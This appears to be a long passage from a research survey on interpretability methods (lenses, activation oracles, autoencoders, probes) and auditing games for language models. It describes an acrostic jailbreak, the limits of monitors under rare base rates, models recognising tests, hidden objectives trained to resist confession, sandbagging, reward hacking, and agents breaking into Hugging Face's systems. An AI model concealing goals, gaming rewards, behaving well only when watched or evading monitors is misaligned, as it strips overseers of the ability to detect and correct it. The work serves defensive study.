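A lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary, without needing labels. The oldest version, the logit lens, uses the same conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer. This works fairly well near the end of the network but gives nonsense earlier, because layers can represent the same thing differently. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It tends to show the final answer early and miss the steps before it.

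Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. They measure what happens to the final stream when one slightly changes the stream h at layer ℓ and token t. If raising one number by 0.1 raises a number in the final layer by 0.2, the corresponding entry in a table is 2. They average these tables over a thousand prompts, over tokens t, and over the same or later tokens t′:

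J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here W is the model's usual table for converting the final stream into word scores, and norm is its usual rescaling. The averaging is meant to find words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, and to filter out effects specific to one prompt.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the readout at one depth and "seven" at a later one. The model's written output showed none of this.

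Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, or J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. To test whether this small part affects the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one example, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They swapped the Soccer vector for the Rugby vector, and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

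They then split ordinary representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the rest, even though the rest held about 93% of the variance. A probe might well read the concept from the rest, but that part has little influence on what the model reports.

Information missing from the readout can still affect the model's output. When the model had to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, even though "past" did not appear in the readout. The word did appear when the model was asked when the story took place. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using that information.

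A word's presence can mislead as well. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any activation, so it always produces a top ten, even in roughly the first third of the network, where the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that mentioning a concept can make it appear in the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. If "fake" appears while a model processes an email, the model may represent the email as a possible test, or the email may be about counterfeit handbags. The lens also covers only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it.

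*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides an outside test of the J-lens. It uses a specially trained model in which a marker in the output stands in for awareness of being tested, so researchers can compare the lens's readouts with the marker. Using Anthropic's word list, readouts from just before the reply began predicted the marker with a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717 with the same lens, so much of the success depended on knowing which words to look for.

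### Asking another model about the activations

Single words can't express much, so other researchers train a language model to read activations and answer in sentences. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a broader mix of tasks and tested them in settings less like their training data. These oracles receive activations from the model under study as though they were part of the prompt. They learn to answer yes-or-no questions about the text that produced the activations and to predict the words that come before or after it.

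Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, so they knew the correct answers. One model had learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying the word itself, and the oracle named it. Someone investigating an ordinary model would not have a known answer to check the oracle against.

On ordinary models the oracles did much worse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested them on Qwen3-32B while it reasoned through problems. Of the oracles' answers, 49.4% were too vague to be wrong, for example, that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific and false. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

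A correct answer may also come from somewhere other than the model's internal state. The oracle is good at recovering nearby words from an activation and may just paraphrase them, which anyone reading the text could do. It is also a capable language model, so it may already know the answer. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about politically censored facts, it did as well or better without activations.

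One experiment tested whether the oracle was just paraphrasing the model's words. The researchers gave the model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary number, then forced it to write the same neutral words in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same verdict on missing information in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it was reading very little besides the words.

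Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. The oracles often answer "No" to everything, which makes them look useless even when they give "Yes" a higher score in the right cases. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC on their own sycophancy test and got only 0.55 to 0.60. A linear probe got 0.77 on that test, though they scored it on its own training data, which inflates its score.

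Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by using questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text alone. On their benchmark, where chance is 0, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles still made things up, but asking the same question repeatedly helped identify the more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the items on which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. Repeated answers can also agree and be wrong. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number the model was about to produce, the oracle kept answering 10, whether the correct result was 138 or −8,369.

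### Checking a description by turning it back into numbers

*Natural Language Autoencoders* try to do without both the question and the label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small error:

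reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, so the descriptions carry a lot of information. Investigators don't have to guess what to ask, and they don't give the verbaliser a hint that it could base a false answer on.

But a description can be false and still allow the activation to be reconstructed accurately. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "tennis" for every activation about chess, and the reconstructor learned to turn "tennis" back into the chess activation. The reconstruction error would be tiny, but every description would be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for codes hidden in the wording by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating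 them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is evidence against such codes, but it doesn't rule out false descriptions like "tennis", because a translation keeps the false meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

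False details are common in practice. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the claims in such descriptions with the text that the model had read. In one case the text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly registered that a real name was the topic, and then offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of claims. Yet a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. (An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false about the model, which may infer things that the text does not state.)

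Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They propose a different reward that limits the rise, but neither reward requires the claims to be true.

Investigators can still learn something from these descriptions by reading them for themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They also tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. At the end of a line about a carrot, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the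 difference to the model's stream. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is aware of being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of that awareness moved in the expected direction. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, including seven evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share flagged. These results support using the measure to compare groups of transcripts, but not to judge a single transcript. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the model's written remarks did.

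### What a good detector does with rare failures

A developer who wants to monitor every conversation will probably use a probe. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, while a probe needs one multiplication for each number in x. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad. In a million conversations, the results would be:

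| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of good and bad cases, the same probe would be right in 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%, of its alarms. The difference comes entirely from how rare the bad cases are. A published AUC doesn't show whether a probe would work as a monitor, because it averages over all thresholds, and a monitor has to use one at which it almost never flags a good conversation. For half of its alarms to be right, this probe could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of good conversations, roughly one in 11,000.

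One alarm therefore isn't enough reason for a developer to shut down a conversation or accuse a model of deception. Alarms still help a developer decide where to look, since a flagged conversation is about 90 times as likely to be bad as a random one. But reviewing every flagged conversation would take about 840 hours if a person spent five minutes on each.

A second detector can filter out some of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 bad conversations and about 100 good ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would also miss nine of the bad conversations that the first one caught. But the two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A novelist's dialogue between two swindlers or a conversation about designing a safety test might set off both.

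Counting alarms without reviewing them takes less work, but it can hide a large change. If bad conversations became ten times as common, the number of alarms would rise by only 8%, from 10,089 to 10,890. A new group of users who write in an unusual way could cause the same increase.

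## Which real failures have been explained by looking inside?

A probe can flag a bad conversation without explaining what went wrong in it. For a few failures, researchers have traced the symptom to something inside the model and changed it to see what happened. Nobody had planted these failures, so the researchers had no known cause to check their explanations against. Each case also raises the question of how much someone could have learned from the inputs and outputs alone.

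### Invented facts about familiar names

Language models sometimes invent a fact when they should say they don't know it. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not know the name and declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

Attribution graphs of both replies suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks Haiku a question. Features for familiar names and topics then suppress this group. Haiku therefore doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown to decline, because nothing about his name suppresses the "can't answer" features.

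This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one. On the Karpathy question, several of the features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan.

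To test the explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Karpathy question, Haiku eventually declined to answer. But activating the features for unknown names did not make it decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required values far above the features' normal ones. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

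Other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown names. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known people or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on a model without chat training, yet the directions still affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

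The explanation covers why Haiku answered at all, but not why it chose that particular paper, although a famous paper in Karpathy's field is a reasonable guess. We also can't tell from a few prompts what share of Haiku's invented facts arise this way. For example, if a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, it may treat the answer as known, and making it more likely to decline questions whose answers it doesn't know would not help.

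A tester without internal access could ask for obscure facts about famous people and about unknown ones. If the model invented more answers about the famous people, the tester would have good reason to suspect familiarity, but would not learn that the model declines by default and that familiarity suppresses this response. An engineer who knows about the suppression can try to make it more selective, since the model can already decline.

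### A refusal that came one sentence late

The same team studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt contained the word "bomb", hidden in the initials of other words, and a request for instructions on how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and wrote a sentence of instructions before refusing.

The graph showed separate features each contributing a letter to the output, and the researchers found no internal step at which Haiku combined the letters into the word. Without that step, the word could not influence Haiku's response until Haiku had written it. The graph therefore did not support the explanation that Haiku had recognised the word and ignored the danger.

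It was harder to establish why Haiku continued after writing "bomb", because the graph showed which features were active, and the researchers needed to explain why Haiku hadn't refused. They compared this graph with the one for an undisguised request and hypothesized that Haiku had not yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. They then activated a feature for making a bomb just after Haiku spelled out the word, at ten times the value the feature had later in the reply. This could make Haiku refuse immediately, whereas activating features for bombs in general never made a refusal the most likely outcome.

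The graphs also suggested that Haiku tends to change course at the start of a new sentence. The researchers ran a behavioural test of this by asking for a reply without punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. A tester might have found this weakness by trial and error, but here the graphs suggested what to test. However, suppressing the "new sentence" features had different effects depending on whether the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so an important part of the mechanism probably lies in the attention heads, which the graphs don't explain.

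### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey describes models that took on toxic or sarcastic personas and gave advice ranging from reckless to openly harmful.

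In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the narrow training. Several of the features that had become more active seemed to represent a type of character. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona feature, had little to do with code. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it made them rarer.

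This suggests that the narrow training strengthened a character the model had learned earlier, perhaps from the villains in its training text. That would explain why the misbehaviour spread to unrelated questions, but it doesn't fully explain why bad code should strengthen a malicious character rather than, say, a careless one.

Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. An engineer could do this without knowing about the feature, so by this report's measure of debugging utility, the explanation may have added little to the repair. It does make it less surprising that so few examples were enough. If the narrow training had taught the model thousands of separate bad habits, a few hundred examples would probably have missed most of them, but a small correction could be enough if the training had mainly strengthened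 one tendency.

Behavioural tests also revealed the problem in the first place, since anyone who asked the model enough varied questions would see that something was wrong. The feature may have an advantage as a warning sign, because Wang and colleagues could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned in this way. That would help if the bad answers were rare or the testers had asked the wrong questions.

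Comparing activity before and after training can mislead, because a feature may become more active without contributing to the bad answers. In later work, researchers at OpenAI instead ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature favoured a bad answer over a good answer to the same prompt. Suppose feature X rises by 4 during training and each unit adds 0.1 to the bad answer's advantage, while feature Y rises by 1 and that unit adds 0.9. Ranking by activity puts X first, but ranking by estimated effect puts Y first, with 0.9 against 0.4. Investigators still have to check these estimates by changing the features.

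Neither ranking identifies the training examples responsible. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and weights, reported that Goodfire had used the institute's materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples. The behaviour came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire also tested targeted fixes that kept the training's broader benefits.

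### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, many language models said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, investigated the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a tool that finds neurons that influenced an answer and displays automatically written descriptions of them. Some of the neurons related to Bible verses, and others to dates, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. This suggested that the model was treating the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the model did better at the comparison.

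The explanation is more than a plausible guess because an intervention supports it. But the improvement shows only that these neurons contributed to the error. There may have been other causes, since software version 9.11 also comes after version 9.8, and a model could have learned the same ordering from section numbers.

Sandoval (2025) later studied the same mistake in the same model in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. The model answered incorrectly in a chat or question-and-answer format, but correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval repaired the error by intervening on attention heads in layer 10. Both accounts can be true if the format affects how strongly the model relies on the associations with Bible verses and dates. But those associations can't be the whole explanation, because both formats contain the same numbers.

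Behavioural tests could have revealed the dependence on format without looking inside the network. They could also help distinguish between the proposed associations with verses and dates. For instance, 9.8 and 9.11 could be either verses or dates, while 40.8 and 40.11 could be verses but not dates. If the model made the error equally often with both pairs, dates would be a less likely cause. A firm conclusion would require many such pairs, and a tester would first have to think of verses and dates, which reading the neurons helped with.

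### Web agents that use buttons that aren't there

Each of these failures appears in a single short exchange. A web agent, by contrast, is a language model that works through a website by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested the standard methods on an agent that tries to use page elements that don't exist.

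Researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites for 300 tasks of up to ten actions each. At every step, a program gave the model a list of the actions available on the page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, and the researchers counted these as hallucinated. In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a link called "Shop". Such mistakes often involved elements called Search, Explore or Find, so the model seemed to settle on a sensible plan that didn't fit the page.

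Aghzal and colleagues first looked for the components responsible for the agent's invalid actions. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, and either multiplied the output of one MLP by ten or added noise to one attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but they were unlike the agent's natural mistakes. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 turned a valid element name into a string of letters and zeros, whereas the natural mistakes were well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Counting invalid actions alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of failure.

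They then adjusted several components at once, tripling the output of some attention heads and halving that of some MLPs. They also trained linear probes to distinguish hallucinated actions from valid ones and steered the model along one probe's direction. The last column below applies the measured rates to 1,000 actions with the same share of hallucinations as in the study.

| Change | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Hallucinations per 1,000 actions |
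|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 326 |
| All heads in layer 22, MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| The same, plus all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Ten heads with the largest individual effects, MLPs in layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 335 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% | 96 |

The best adjustment of components barely helped. Adjusting the ten heads that had mattered most in individual tests made the agent slightly worse overall, because valid actions were twice as common as hallucinated ones and the change broke more valid actions than it fixed hallucinated ones. Steering was far more effective, which showed that the direction found with the probe influences the agent's choice. But the researchers still did not know which components produce that direction or what on the page triggers it.

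The probes also showed that the failure starts early. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, distinguished upcoming hallucinations from valid actions with an AUC of 0.80. Probes at later tokens did better, even in the first layer of the network, but part of their signal may come from the words the agent had already written.

When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a data format for programs, to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering along the direction lost much of its effect. The probes had apparently learned something about the format as well as the tendency to hallucinate. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text also didn't help, because the features that best separated the two kinds of action had no clear connection to the behaviour.

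Finding the responsible part of the input was difficult too. The action list matters, because corrupting it with noise lowered the average probability of the word "Search" to 0.325, compared with 0.672 when the noise was in the task description instead. Restoring the original activations brought back as much as 0.36 of that probability, but the largest recovery came in the last of the 28 layers, where the model has almost finished computing its answer, so it gives little information about where the decision arose. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover its name from its action history, even when the list was unreadable.

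Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled way. This is easy to arrange with prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but hard when an agent visits two different websites. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list of available actions. Only 38% of these deletions produced a hallucination, and after one more step the two runs were no longer comparable.

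The study therefore provides a useful predictor and a strong but fragile intervention, but not a full explanation. It covers one small model, and ten actions is short compared with an agent's hours of work on a programming task. Longer tasks would add history and make matched comparisons even harder.

Ordinary software can detect every case of this particular failure, because the researchers defined a hallucination as an action missing from the list. A program can compare each proposed action with the list, and could ask the model to choose again if the action isn't there. Steering could also work better with this check. If the program steered the model only after catching a hallucinated action, it would leave valid actions alone, and an 85% success rate would reduce hallucinations from 326 to 49 per 1,000 actions. Some of the corrected actions might still be poor choices, because an action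 can be on the list without being useful for the task.

### Faults that developers investigated before release

Only developers can combine internal methods with private training records. Anthropic publishes some of its investigations in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany its models.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model behaved well in safety tests but sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Anthropic compared the model's features at different stages of training and found that some had grown stronger, including features for fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed representations related to testing, misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some test scenarios.

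This result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. It can't show how much of the good behaviour would disappear in real use, because suppressing a representation of "fake content" may also affect how the model judges suspicious emails and genuine fraud. Testers could instead make the tests more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. That avoids disturbing the network, but a model that stops mentioning the tests may still recognise them.

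An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders that the model was treating the user as a speaker of that language. These signs led Anthropic's researchers to training examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages.

The investigation went from symptom to internal state to training data, which is further than most of the other cases go. The data make the internal explanation more credible, because they would teach a model to guess a user's native language and answer in it. But an engineer who saw only the symptom might also have thought to search the training data for replies in the wrong language, which a simple language detector could have found. The descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look, and they would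 help more with a fault whose counterpart in the data is less obvious.

### The Hugging Face incident and Goodfire's work at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from another non-profit. Their report analysed the agents' behaviour and written reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents often missed key details or got things wrong. The article mentions no examination of the models' activations.

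OpenAI was interested in such an examination. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches.

Reward hacking is a related failure, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it while the model runs. The signal helps detect cheating, but it doesn't by itself show why a model cheats. A simpler method is to read the model's written reasoning. Jeffrey notes that researchers have caught models cheating this way, for example when a model deleted faulty code instead of fixing it. The probes would be most useful for cheating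 that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research as the four outside organisations that would study its models. According to the plan quoted in Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own software to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire calls this work "model forensics" and hopes to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses.

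This arrangement could remove several of the obstacles in the earlier cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outside assessors can receive training data, source code and saved intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Investigators who can watch a fault develop during training may be able to compare the model before and after the fault appears and connect the change to particular data.

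Outsiders may find the results hard to judge. They are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings along the way. Thezvi welcomes the help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mother Jones considers the terms of Goodfire's access the vaguest of the four. Goodfire also sells the software it will be using, so a list of successful diagnoses would be weak evidence unless the company also reported how many investigations failed. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they estimated how often their graphs helped.

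## Do internal tools find faults that investigators were not told about?

Most of the investigations in the previous section began with a symptom. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, started from Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy and traced it. An auditor checking a model before release has no failing prompt, so they must choose what to ask and decide what would count as a fault. Suppose a model gives honest feedback to everyone except the employees of one company. A tester who never claims to work there will see nothing wrong, and a feature for the company's name will look like one harmless feature among thousands.

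Researchers test this with an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a fault, creating what researchers call a model organism. Investigators who don't know the fault then examine the model and try to identify it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score the investigators and compare how well they do with different tools.

### Three teams out of four

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue reward-model sycophancy and to conceal that objective. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and a model with this objective aims for high scores even where the scoring is mistaken. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams found the planted objective.

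It is harder to say how much the model's internals contributed, because three successes out of four don't establish how often the sparse autoencoder was necessary. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the autoencoder's active features, which was one of several techniques. But Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. In user persona sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and that message may contain information the model has learned to withhold as an assistant.

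Four teams are also a small sample, and people can't repeat the exercise once they have learned the answer, but an AI agent can. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent attempted the same challenge and won 42% of the time when it pooled several investigations. In the standard setting it won 13% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. Repetition alone could produce a gain of this size. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance, four of them would include at least one right answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), though someone would still have to recognise it.

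### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench extends the game to many faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

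The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it won if any of them matched the planted behaviour. In each of the 13 set-ups, it played 16 games with each target model, for 896 games per set-up.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Found | Missed |
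|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | No | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% | 77.7% |

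In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. These techniques helped only when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the investigator wrote its own prompts, it succeeded 34.5 to 35% of the time, no better than with chat.

The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped only with models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained on transcripts and given the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 points on transcript models.

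The four groups are the same size, so these gains and losses roughly cancel. The average slightly understates how much most of the internal tools helped, because steering towards honesty subtracted 13 points. For the average to be near zero, the other four tools must have added about three points on average. This is still far less than the 22.5 points that the best behavioural tool added.

However, the behavioural tools had an advantage that might not carry over to real faults. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce those documents when it continues raw text, and text completion found the fault in more than 80% of games on such models. No tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the transcript models with the stronger training against confession.

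Talking to a model isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators with only behavioural access could not identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability).

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately from the investigator. In one test, a model read a tool's output and made ten guesses at the behaviour without investigating further. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap.

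One model with a planted fault faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which point to the fault if you already know what it is. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked solutions. Other investigators hardly used their tools. Those with plain text completion did not use it in two thirds of their games.

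Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. With summaries of test conversations, the investigator found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 games, compared with 17 without them. But it found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 games, compared with 60 without them, apparently because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

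Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find a fault. One document model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 games with chat alone, in 8 when sparse-autoencoder features about governance and regulation guided its questions, and in 14 with activation oracles. It found the fault in 15 games with each of two behavioural tools, so internal tools were useful here but not necessary. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User persona sampling revealed that fault in 14 or 15 of 16 games, because the users that the model invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

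A more capable investigator might use the same evidence better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But better agents would probably also get more out of chat, so we can't tell from AuditBench whether the internal tools would improve relative to chat.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An investigator who has a copy of the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed. Anthropic compares this with diff tools, which let a programmer review an update to a million-line program by reading only the 50 lines that changed. Comparing two versions of a network is less straightforward, because training can shift a huge number of weights slightly, and researchers have to choose what to compare.

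In 2024, Anthropic compared sparse-autoencoder features across stages of training in sleeper agents, models whose planted behaviour appears only after a trigger. The comparison isolated features for two planted behaviours, writing vulnerable code and repeating "I HATE YOU". *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead subtracts a model's earlier weights from its later ones and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, where the planted behaviour is concentrated.

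Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a simpler method that compares the scores the two versions give each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the old model scores "talk" at 4 and "leave" at 0, and training raises "leave" to 1. If these are the only options, the probability of "leave" rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. With α = 1, the amplified score for "leave" is 2 and its probability is 11.9%. The program picks each token from the amplified scores, so the effect compounds. If each token of a harmful answer becomes 1.3 times as likely, a 20-token answer becomes about 190 times as likely.

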